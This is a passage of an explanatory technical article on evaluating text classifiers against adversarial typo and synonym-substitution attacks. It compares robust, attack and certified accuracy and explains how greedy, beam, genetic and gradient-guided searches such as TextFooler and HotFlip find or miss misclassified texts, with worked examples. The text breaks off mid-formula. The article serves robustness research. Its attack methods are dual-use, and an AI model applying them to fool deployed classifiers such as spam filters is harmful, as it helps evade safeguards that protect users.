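# Why accuracy under heuristic attack overstates the robustness of text classifiers

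## What robust accuracy is, and why an attack only bounds it from above

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. Developers usually judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of labelled test texts they label correctly.

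High accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to accuracy on deliberately altered ones. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a network that correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an attack. A typo attack changes letters inside words. A word-substitution attack, like this one, swaps words for near-synonyms. In both, the change should not lead a human reader to a different label.

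Spammers have an obvious use for such texts. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that they are worth studying even without a real attacker, because a system that withstands a determined search for errors is unlikely to fail through ordinary bad luck. The right measure for both concerns is robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly no matter which allowed change the attacker picks. Robust accuracy usually takes too much computation to calculate, so researchers commonly run an attack and report the share of texts still labelled correctly afterwards. This share is always at least as high as robust accuracy.

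### The set of allowed changes

Robust accuracy has no definite value until somebody fixes which changes count. The perturbation set of a text x, written B(x), contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit, and also x itself. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, build it word by word. Each word xᵢ has its own set B(xᵢ) of permitted forms, and the attacker chooses one form for every word, independently of the other choices:

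B(x) = { (z₁, …, z_L) : zᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) for every i }

where L is the number of words. Their typo rule allows at most one edit per word: insert a lowercase letter, delete a letter, replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters must stay in place. Under this rule "the movie was miserable" may become "thae mvie wis misreable", but not "th movie as miserable", which loses the last letter of one word and the first letter of another.

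For word substitution, Jia and colleagues use the same construction with a different set of substitutes for each word. They start from at most eight close neighbours of the word in a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart, and drop any that make the sentence much less probable under a language model (a program that estimates how likely a string of words is).

### Four accuracies and their order

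The test set has n texts, where xᵢ now stands for the i-th text and yᵢ for its correct label. The classifier gives a text z the label f(z), and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

- Standard accuracy = (1/n) Σ sᵢ, with sᵢ = 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ].
- Exact robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ rᵢ, with rᵢ = min over all z in B(xᵢ) of 1[f(z) = yᵢ].
- Attack accuracy = (1/n) Σ aᵢ, with aᵢ = 1[f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ], where A(xᵢ) is the one member of B(xᵢ) that the attack A has chosen.
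- Certified accuracy = (1/n) Σ cᵢ, with cᵢ = 1 if a proof shows that f(z) = yᵢ for every z in B(xᵢ), and cᵢ = 0 if there is no such proof.

The minimum in the second formula expresses the phrase "no matter which change", because a single misclassified member of B(xᵢ) makes rᵢ equal 0. Jones and colleagues write the first three quantities as expectations over the distribution of texts, which become the averages above on a finite test set. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) call the exact figure oracle accuracy in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

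The four figures stand in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

It is enough to prove both inequalities for one text. If cᵢ = 1, a proof guarantees the correct label on all of B(xᵢ), so rᵢ = 1 as well. If cᵢ = 0, then cᵢ ≤ rᵢ because rᵢ is never negative. Also, rᵢ is a minimum over B(xᵢ), which contains A(xᵢ), so rᵢ ≤ aᵢ. Averaging over the n texts gives the result.

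Since x belongs to B(x), exact robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, by the same argument. Attack accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy either if the attack returns the original text whenever the classifier already misclassifies it.

The proof holds however weak the attack is. If an attack returned every text unchanged, accuracy under that attack would equal standard accuracy, which is a valid but useless upper bound on robust accuracy.

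The margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, makes the order easier to picture. A text with a margin below zero is misclassified, so (ties aside) the classifier is robust on xᵢ exactly when the smallest margin in B(xᵢ) is above zero. An attack evaluates the margin at some members of the set, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum. A certificate uses a lower bound on that minimum. Interval bound propagation, for instance, computes one by carrying lower and upper limits through the network. The bound may be so far below the true minimum that a robust text gets no certificate.

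### Why nobody simply tries every text

Enumeration, or running the classifier on every member of B(x), would yield rᵢ directly. Carlini and colleagues note that this kind of brute force can often compute the worst case in theory but is usually intractable in practice. When each word can change independently, the number of possible versions is the product of the number of options for each word. Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 possible versions of the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable".

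The number follows from their typo rule. A word with k letters between its first and its last has k + 1 places to insert one of 26 letters. If the word has no doubled letters, inserting a copy of an inner letter before or after it gives the same result, so insertions produce 26(k + 1) − k distinct forms. Deletions add k, replacements 25k, swaps k − 1, and the unaltered word 1, for a total of 52k + 26. "The" and "was" have one inner letter each and so 78 forms, "movie" has 182, and "miserable" has 390. Together, the four words can be combined in 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 ways. At a thousand texts per second, going through all of them takes five days.

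Longer texts have too many versions to enumerate. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, Jones and colleagues report an average of 10^97 versions per example, against about 5 million if the attacker may alter only two words. Synonyms offer fewer choices per word, but whole reviews have many more words. Under the substitution rule of Jia and colleagues, IMDB film reviews have a median of 10^31 versions and a maximum of 10^271. A machine that classified a million texts per second would need about 3 × 10^17 years for the median review. Enumeration can stop at the first error, so it has to check every version only when the classifier is robust on that text.

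When the set of allowed versions is small, every version can be checked. For the sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", Huang and colleagues allow at most three typos and let a character change only into one of its neighbours on the keyboard, which leaves 2,951 versions to check. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, allow any single insertion, deletion or replacement of a character. Their largest sets hold 33,742 versions on SST-2 and 85,686 on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, compared with at most 206 and 722 for one typo under the keyboard-neighbour rule. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could still check all of these for a small network. A second edit multiplies the count by tens of thousands, and their brute-force run for two edits did not finish in the time available.

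### What a failed search leaves open

One misclassified member of B(x) proves that the classifier is not robust on x, since anyone can run the classifier on that member and see the wrong label. A search that finds no such member does not prove robustness, because the attack may have been too weak to find one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A flaw in the proof removes the reason to believe the theorem, though the theorem may still be true. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since the claim is that no attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

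A failed search can be weak evidence that a sentence is robust. Suppose the classifier mislabels exactly one of the 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". A search that tried a million different versions at random would have about a 1 in 432 chance of finding it. If the search missed it, the sentence would be counted as robust even though rᵢ is 0. Actual attacks do much better than random sampling because they use the classifier's scores or gradients to guide the search, but a search guided by scores can also miss errors that the scores don't lead it to.

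Evaluators can at least check whether an attack can succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by planting an error for it to find. For each test input, they keep the network's other layers and replace the last with a new one, trained to separate slightly altered copies of the input from copies altered to the allowed limit. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, the modified classifier must change its label somewhere inside the allowed region. They then run the unchanged attack on the modified classifier. They also measure how often random sampling finds a planted error, which shows how hard the test was.

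If an attack misses an error known to exist, its failure to find errors in the original classifier does not support the claim that there are none. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. All thirteen defences were for images, whose pixel values can be raised or lowered by small amounts, so the test would need adapting for letters and words. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because an attack may find the planted error and still miss a natural one.

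### When the upper bound holds

The proof depends on conditions that an evaluation can break unnoticed. The first is that every attacked text lies in B(x). If the attack submits a text outside the set, attack accuracy can drop below exact robust accuracy, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist that an attack stay within the defence's stated limits. An error outside those limits may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute a claim of robustness within them.

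The definition of B(x) must also determine exactly which texts belong to it. In an earlier word-substitution attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the search changed one word at a time and recomputed the permitted substitutes from the altered text. One change could therefore permit or forbid another, and a word could drift away from its original meaning over several steps. Jia and colleagues fixed the substitutes relative to the original text and forbade repeated substitution of the same word, so B(x) no longer depends on the sequence of changes the search makes.

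An attack that searches only part of B(x) still gives a valid upper bound, though it may be looser, because every text it returns belongs to the full set. For speed, when Jones and colleagues attack ordinary classifiers, they sample no more typos of each word than the word has letters. They correctly present the resulting figures as upper bounds.

The figures being compared must also come from the same classifier and the same test texts. The inequality holds for each text, and so for the average over those texts, but it need not hold between averages over different samples. With 1,000 texts and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so an attack figure from one sample could fall below an exact figure from another by chance. Jia and colleagues tested only 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB reviews because their attack was slow, but they computed both the attack figure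 and the certified figure on those reviews.

Finally, the classifier must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same text the same label. Some defences add fresh randomness at every run, so f(z) is no longer a single value. If a classifier errs at random on 1% of its runs, whatever the text, an attack that queries it up to 500 times and stops at the first error will find one about 99% of the time, even though no text in B(x) is harder than any other. Counting these errors as successful attacks brings attack accuracy close to zero, although the classifier would label nearly all of the chosen texts correctly if it were run on them again.

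Randomness in the classifier can also send the attack's search in the wrong direction and make a fragile classifier look robust. Carlini and colleagues advise repeating each step of the attack over several random draws, and checking that the attack works when the randomness is fixed at one value. Fixing the randomness makes the classifier deterministic again, and the bound then applies to that fixed version.

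### The gap and the share found

Ten invented test texts are enough to show all four figures at once.

| Texts | Unaltered | After the attack | All of B(x) | Proof of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct | no |
| 4, 5 | correct | correct | contains an error | no |
| 6, 7, 8 | correct | wrong | contains an error | no |
| 9, 10 | wrong | wrong | contains an error | no |
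| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** | **20%** |

The gap is attack accuracy minus exact robust accuracy, here 20 percentage points. For each text, aᵢ − rᵢ is either 0 or 1, because rᵢ ≤ aᵢ. It is 1 exactly when the classifier is right on the version that the attack returned but wrong on some other member of B(xᵢ), so the gap is the share of test texts for which this happens. In the table these are texts 4 and 5. Text 3 is robust, but the proof method could not establish that, so the method's lower bound falls below exact robust accuracy.

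Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had defined the same difference for image classifiers in terms of loss, and called it a model's obscurity to an adversary. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, obscurity equals the gap. They also point out that this difference is a bias. Standard accuracy on a random test set is right on average, and a larger test set brings it closer to the true value. Attack accuracy errs only by being too high, and adding test texts makes the estimate more precise without removing that error.

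Even when exact robust accuracy is unknown, a stronger attack can establish a minimum for the weaker attack's gap. Accuracy under the stronger attack is also an upper bound, so the gap is at least the difference between the two attack figures. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, and less than 10% under a stronger one. The first attack's gap was therefore more than 65 points. For another image defence, the High-level Guided Denoiser, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. Robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero, so the gap was exactly 75 points.

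Combining two equally strong attacks can also give a tighter bound than either gives alone. Suppose a second attack breaks texts 4, 5 and 6 of the ten, which also leaves 50% accuracy. If we count a text as broken when either attack breaks it, only texts 1 to 3 survive, and the resulting 30% is the exact robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks text by text in this way over reporting the best single attack. The proof above still applies, because the lowest mark among several members of B(x) can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set.

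The second number worth having is the share found. Of the texts that are correct unaltered but can be broken, it is the fraction that the attack breaks:

share found = (standard − attack) / (standard − exact)

In the example this is (80 − 50) / (80 − 30) = 3/5. Texts 4 to 8 can be broken, and the attack broke 6, 7 and 8. (If no correctly labelled text can be broken, the denominator is zero and the share has no value.) Rearranging gives the link between the two numbers:

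gap = (1 − share found) × (standard − exact)

The gap between accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy measures the error in the published figure, while the share of breakable texts that the attack finds measures how well the search did on that classifier. Neither can be worked out from the other alone. Suppose two classifiers each have 90% standard accuracy, and an attack leaves a gap of 2 points on both. If the first has an exact robust accuracy of 88%, the attack found none of its breakable texts. If the second has an exact robust accuracy of 10%, the attack found 78 of every 80. Similarly, an attack that finds three fifths of the breakable texts overstates robustness by 20 points when half of all texts are breakable, but by only 2 points when one in twenty is.

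An attack's strength depends on the classifier it faces, as Zimmermann and colleagues stress, so an attack that finds a share of 3/5 on one model may not find the same share on the next. We therefore can't measure the share found once, on a small classifier that permits enumeration, and then correct every later attack figure by dividing by it.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report all four figures for small networks with a single convolutional layer, allowing one edit per text, on the first 1,000 test items of AG-News, averaged over three training runs. The version with the highest standard accuracy scored 74.80%. Its accuracy fell to 62.20% under Charmer, a character-level attack, and to 62.07% under enumeration, while their proof method certified 38.80%. The gap is 0.13 points, or about 4 of the 3,000 combinations of text and trained network, and the share found is 99%. The attack figure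 was therefore nearly exact, while the certified figure was about 23 points too low. With two edits, Charmer left 46.47% and the proof covered 13.93%. Enumeration was infeasible, so the exact figure could be anywhere between those two, and neither the gap nor the share found can be calculated.

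## How greedy, beam, genetic and gradient-guided searches miss misclassified texts

An attack can run the classifier on only a small part of B(x), so it needs a rule for choosing which versions to try. Nobody knows a fast rule that always finds the most damaging one. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding it is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers. A method that always found it quickly could also quickly solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which has no known fast method.

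Published attacks rely on heuristics. They change a text slightly, check the classifier's scores, and continue from the versions with the lowest score for the correct label. This works well when successive changes steadily lower that score, but it misses misclassified texts that can be reached only through versions the attack discards.

### Greedy and beam search on a three-word text

Take a text of three words, each with one permitted substitute. Write 0 for an original word and 1 for its substitute, so that 011 is the version with the second and third words replaced. A classifier with two labels gives the eight versions these margins:

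| Version | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Only 011 is misclassified. Replacing word 2 alone or word 3 alone raises the margin.

Greedy search tries each substitution separately, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, and repeats from there. It compares 100, 010 and 001 and keeps 100. From 100 it compares 110 and 101 and keeps 101. From 101 it can only try 111, which has a margin of 0.3, so the search ends without finding a misclassified text. It has run the classifier on seven of the eight versions and skipped 011, the misclassified one. Enumeration finds 011 in at most eight queries, where a query is one run of the classifier.

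Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, made greedy search cheaper by fixing the order of the words in advance. Their attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a deletion changes the label outright, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's importance. It sets aside stop words such as "the" and "when", sorts the rest with the most important word first, and visits each word once:

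1. It collects up to 50 near neighbours of the word from a vector space built for synonyms, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It removes candidates with a different part of speech, and candidates that move the meaning of the sentence too far according to a separate network.
3. It runs the classifier on the text with each remaining candidate in place.
4. If any candidate changes the label, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, provided that one lowers it at all, and moves to the next word.

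TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language network from 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of film-review sentences, with an average of 166 queries per text. But it fails on the three-word text regardless of how it ranks the words. If it reaches word 2 or word 3 before word 1, it rejects the substitute because the margin would rise. Once it has replaced word 1, it cannot reach 011 because it never revisits a word. An attack that accepted the best substitute even when it raised the margin would find 011, but only if it visited words 2 and 3 first.

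Beam search keeps several partial solutions at each step instead of one. With a beam width of 2, it keeps 100 and 010 after the first step. Their extensions are 110, 101 and 011, and 011 is the error. The search used seven queries, as many as the greedy search that missed it.

The extra queries that beam search needs increase with text length. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) consider a text of W words with k substitutes each. The number of queries grows as W·k for greedy search in a fixed word order, as W²·k for greedy search that reconsiders every word at each step, and as b·W²·k for a beam of width b. Even a wider beam can still miss a misclassified text. Suppose the text has a fourth word, and replacing it alone gives a margin of 0.9. A beam of width 2 now keeps that version and the one with word 1 replaced. It drops the versions with word 2 or word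 3 replaced, and because the search never undoes a substitution, it can no longer reach the version in which only those two words change.

### The genetic attack

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) search with a population of 60 altered texts. Each mutation picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, and collects its eight nearest neighbours in a synonym space. It discards any beyond a fixed distance, keeps the four that fit the context best according to a language model, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The first generation consists of 60 separate mutations of the original text.

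If the best text in a generation gets the wrong label, the search stops. Otherwise that text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack builds the other 59 from pairs of parents. A text's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label for that text. Each word in the child comes from one of the two parents at random, and the attack then mutates the child once more. If no text gets the wrong label within 20 generations, the search fails.

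Because a genetic attack chooses parents at random, it can select texts that look unpromising. If a softmax turns the scores of the three-word example into probabilities, the wrong label has probability 0.33 for 100 and 0.23 for 010. In a first generation divided evenly among 100, 010 and 001, the attack would draw 010 as a parent about 30% of the time. Mutating its third word then produces 011, the misclassified text. The attack would almost certainly find the error in a text this short, but on a long one it may run out of generations, and the result may change from run to run with the random draws.

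Alzantot and colleagues tested how much their genetic attack gained from evolving a population of texts by comparing it with a baseline that applied the same mutation greedily to a single text. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, trained on IMDB film reviews. On 1,000 reviews that it labelled correctly, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% and the baseline on 52%. An evaluation that used only the baseline would have counted nearly half of the reviews as robust, although the genetic attack fooled the classifier on almost all of them.

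### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

Attackers with access to the network's internals can use its gradient to avoid trying every swap. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for a classifier that reads single characters. The network receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b at position j of word i therefore adds a vector v to the input, with −1 at the place for a, +1 at the place for b, and zeros elsewhere. Let J be the loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. To first order,

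J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all of these derivatives, and so an estimate for every possible swap. Without them, each swap would need its own run of the classifier, and a text of 200 letters from an alphabet of 26 allows 5,000 single swaps. In a news item about the township of Soweto, HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier's label changed from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%.

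For several swaps HotFlip uses a beam search. It recomputes the gradient after each swap and scores a sequence c₁, c₂, c₃ by adding the estimates:

score = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

Here x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two swaps. The search thus ranks partial solutions by estimated loss, without measuring each candidate's loss. An insertion or deletion shifts the later letters of the word by one place, so the search treats it as N swaps and divides the estimate by √(2N) to make it comparable with the estimate for a single swap.

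On AG-News, this search used a beam of width 10 and changed at most 10% of the characters. It caused errors on more than 90% of the texts it attacked, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. A greedy version succeeded less often.

### Why a search misses an error that exists

In the three-word example, replacing words 2 and 3 together causes the misclassification. Replacing word 2 alone raises the margin by 0.2 and replacing word 3 alone raises it by 0.3, so adding the two effects predicts a margin of 1.5 for 011. The actual margin is −0.2. Any method that scores changes separately can make this mistake.

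For adversarial training, HotFlip uses a faster attack that computes one gradient at the original text and makes all the top-ranked swaps at once. Training on the resulting texts reduced the success rate of the full beam search from 98.16% to 69.32%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the beam search being stronger than the attack used in training. Testing with the training attack instead would probably have made the classifier look more robust than it was.

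Lei and colleagues used a search that tests substitutions in combination. It picks the five words with the largest gradients, tries every combination of their substitutes, keeps the best, and repeats. On the three-word text, it would try every possible combination. They compared it with greedy search on a convolutional network. Both could replace up to 20% of the words, using the same substitutes. Their search made the network misclassify 45.4% of news articles, against 28.4% for greedy search, 45.3% of emails against 24.9%, and 55.9% of Yelp reviews against 45.0%. It took between a fifth and a third as long. Part of this advantage may come from the random dropout the network applied while classifying, which could hide the effect of replacing one word more easily than the effect of replacing five.

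A second cause is that the gradient can give an inaccurate estimate of a swap's effect. The formula above describes very small changes to the input, but a swap can't be made partially. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, outputs max(0, u), so its slope is zero wherever u is negative. If a swap moves u from −0.5 to 2, the unit's output jumps from 0 to 2, but the change estimated from the gradient at the starting point is zero. Lei and colleagues name this lack of smoothness as a weakness of gradient attacks, and add that the vectors of two synonyms may be far apart.

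In the same comparison, an attack that chose synonyms only by first-order estimates succeeded on just 12.8% of the news articles, 3.4% of the emails and 9.1% of the reviews. Such an attack can't show how many misclassified texts it missed, though Huang and colleagues could check HotFlip against enumeration on short sentences. Attacks that measure the scores directly avoid errors from these estimates, but they also lack guidance if an overconfident classifier gives almost the same scores to every version of a text.

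Short candidate lists also hide errors. Suppose that B(x) allows eight substitutes per word and the attack considers only four. Counting the original word, the attack covers five of the nine options for each word. For ten words, even an exhaustive search of the shorter lists would cover only (5/9)¹⁰ of the combinations, or about 0.3%. The attack misses nothing by using the shorter list if that list defines B(x), but four synonyms per word are not enough to support a claim of robustness to "synonym substitution" in general. Attack software can have such limits built in. The widely used library described in *TextAttack* (2020) includes a version of the genetic attack that cuts eight neighbours per word to four, uses a population of 60 texts, runs for 20 generations and changes at most 20% of the words.

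Searches also miss misclassified texts because they can make only a limited number of queries. The genetic attack scores about 5,000 candidate texts over its 20 generations, a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a typical film review.

When an attack limits the number of changed words, a search that changes more words than necessary can reach the limit before it finds a misclassified text. In Alzantot and colleagues' experiments, the greedy baseline changed 19% of the words on average, close to the permitted 20%, while the genetic attack changed 14.7%. Yoo and colleagues compared searches on Yelp reviews that every search managed to break. With substitutes drawn from a synonym space, greedy search in order of word importance changed 6.85% of the words, and beam search of width 8 changed 3.20%. A 5% limit would therefore make the greedy search fail on some of these reviews, although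 smaller changes that cause misclassification exist. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also justifies beam search on the grounds that replacing words in a fixed order can lead to unnecessary changes.

The limit on changed words also helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random order, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. They held the share of changed words at 16.7%, so the random-order search used many of its allowed changes on words that hardly mattered. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text and found a much smaller effect for BERT on the same dataset. With one of their sources of substitutes, random order fooled BERT on 48.8% of the texts and ranking by deletion on 53.6%. Their substitutes also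 differed from those Jin and colleagues used, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search has a proven minimum performance if the benefit of changing a word shrinks as other words change. To state this, Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. Since the attacker may leave words alone, f never falls when S grows. The function f is submodular if

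f(S ∪ {w}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {w}) − f(T)

whenever S is contained in T and the word w is outside T. The three-word example violates this. With no other word available, permission to change word 3 gains the attacker nothing, since the best choice is to leave it alone. When word 2 is already available, the same permission lowers the smallest reachable margin from 1.0 to −0.2.

If f is submodular, greedy search limited to m words achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score. Let S* be the best set of m words and Sⱼ the greedy set after j steps. Because returns diminish, adding all the words of S* to Sⱼ cannot raise the score by more than the sum of what each would add alone. So at least one of them would close at least 1/m of the remaining difference f(S*) − f(Sⱼ). Greedy search picks a word that is at least as good, so each step leaves at most a fraction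 1 − 1/m of the difference. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original difference is left, which is less than 1/e.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows, non-negative output weights and no softmax, and the proof considers only substitutions that increase the output of every filter. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function, which excludes ReLU. The LSTM in their experiments had 512 hidden units. Computing f(S) exactly also means trying every combination of substitutes for the words in S. TextFooler and similar attacks keep their earlier substitutes fixed, so even a submodular f would not automatically give them the guarantee.

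Greedy search's guarantee applies to the score, but a text is misclassified only if the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1, and the best allowed change would raise it to 0.6, causing an error. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the possible increase of 0.5, which brings the probability to about 0.42. If it achieves only that, the classifier still gives the correct label. From a start of 0.1, the guarantee ensures an error only if the best change raises the probability to at least 0.73. A search can therefore come close to the worst possible score on every text and still miss all the texts whose worst version is just past the threshold.

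### Comparing searches on the same texts

We can use the success rates of two attacks to compare their search methods only if both attacks choose from the same versions of a text. Yoo and colleagues complain that many papers introduced a new search together with new substitutes or looser filters. They therefore ran each search in three fixed settings, taking substitutes from a synonym vector space, from HowNet (a database of units of meaning) or from WordNet (a lexical database of English), with the same filters for all searches. They attacked BERT on three datasets and an LSTM on two, which makes 15 combinations across the three settings. Every search could change each word at most once and had no limit on queries beyond its own stopping rule.

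Besides the searches described above, they tested particle swarm optimisation. It also works with a population of 60 texts, but combines each one with the best version found so far from that text and with the best version found by the whole population. Two of the 15 combinations, both with BERT, show how far the results can spread:

| Search | MR with HowNet: texts broken | Queries | Yelp with WordNet: texts broken | Queries |
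|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 48.8% | 49 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, all words at each step | 78.6% | 214 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 81.2% | 632 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 80.0% | 1,670 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm optimisation found misclassified versions of 82.4% of the attacked MR texts, so at least that many have one. Greedy search ranked by deletion found them for 53.6%, which is at most 65% (53.6/82.4) of the texts that have one. For the Yelp reviews, the upper limit is 72%. The true shares may be lower, since particle swarm optimisation also misses some misclassified versions.

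Particle swarm optimisation beat the beam of width 8 by only 1.2 percentage points on average over all 15 combinations, but by 7.6 points on Yelp, where the texts are much longer. It used 6.3 times as many queries on average, leaving out one extreme case. Using more queries didn't always lead to more errors: the genetic attack used more than the beam in 11 combinations but broke more texts in only one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on networks like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search often comes close to methods that use more queries. But close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't rule out errors that every search missed.

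Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that elaborate searches are hardly needed. They attacked BERT on MR using the synonym space, with strict filters on similarity and grammar. Greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of the texts, beam search of width 8 on 21.8%, and particle swarm optimisation on 22.0%. A random method, which repeatedly drew substitutes and kept those that helped, succeeded on 17.3% with about 15 queries per text. Unlike the others, it could change the same word more than once. Without the filters, nearly every search succeeded on close to 100% of the texts, and the random method succeeded on 98.7%.

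They attribute this to the size of the search space. Under the strict filters, a word in the vocabulary has 0.72 permitted neighbours on average, so a search can often try nearly everything, and the gap is likely to be small. Without filters, misclassified versions are so common that almost any method finds one. Attack accuracy is then already near zero, so the gap is likely to be small there too. The HowNet and WordNet settings of Yoo and colleagues lie between these extremes, and the choice of search changed their results by up to 34 points. Berger and colleagues took their own result to mean that the benchmarks were poor tests of search methods.

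Some recent work still changes the search and the permitted texts at once. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares GAversary, a new genetic attack, with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T. On MR, GAversary lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6% and A2T to 44.3%. BERT's accuracy was 19.5% under GAversary, 36.5% under BAE and 59.8% under A2T.

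But GAversary changed 21.4% of the words in the texts for the convolutional network, against 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. It also did not require replacements to keep the same part of speech or sentences to stay similar to the originals, and in some outputs it replaced "the" with "per". The lower accuracy under GAversary may come from a better search, a larger set of permitted texts, or both, so it does not show how many errors BAE missed among the versions BAE was allowed to use. The amount of searching is also unclear, because the paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another.

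In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) kept the substitutes fixed and varied only how the attack chooses the next word. Their hybrid method deletes whole segments rather than each word in turn, continues inside the segment whose removal lowers the score most, and switches to single words when the segment is short. They used WordNet synonyms to attack six models, including the generative language models GPT-2 and Llama 3. Their main aim was to save queries. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the sentence-based version reduced the average number of queries on IMDB from 425 to 362, while the success rate went from 99% to 98%.

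For GPT-2, however, the method of choosing which word to replace also affected how many errors the attack found. Word-by-word deletion, the standard method, broke 90% of the correctly labelled reviews and one hybrid setting broke 99%, so the standard method found at most 91% of the breakable reviews. Another variant broke only 69%. On DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, all 12 settings broke either 70% or 71%. The remaining reviews may be robust to WordNet substitutions, but all 12 settings replace one word at a time and keep the synonym that lowers the score most, so they could also be missing the same combinations of substitutions.

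## Keyboard typos and synonyms: one attack checked against every possible change

In 2019, Huang and colleagues tested text classifiers with HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, and then with every permitted change to the same test texts. Comparing the two results shows how many errors the attack missed. They could check every change because they kept both the classifiers and the sets of permitted changes small.

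The experiments used SST (introduced above as SST-2), which has 1,821 film-review test sentences labelled positive or negative, and AG-News, which has 7,600 test items in four topics. Each classifier has one convolutional layer, which applies 100 filters to short stretches of text and averages their outputs over the whole text. In the SST classifiers, a linear layer turns these averages into scores. The AG-News classifier has two more hidden layers between the averages and the linear layer. One SST classifier reads words, and the other classifiers read characters.

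### How many versions each text has

For typos, each letter has exactly one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. A text with n letters and up to three typos therefore has

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

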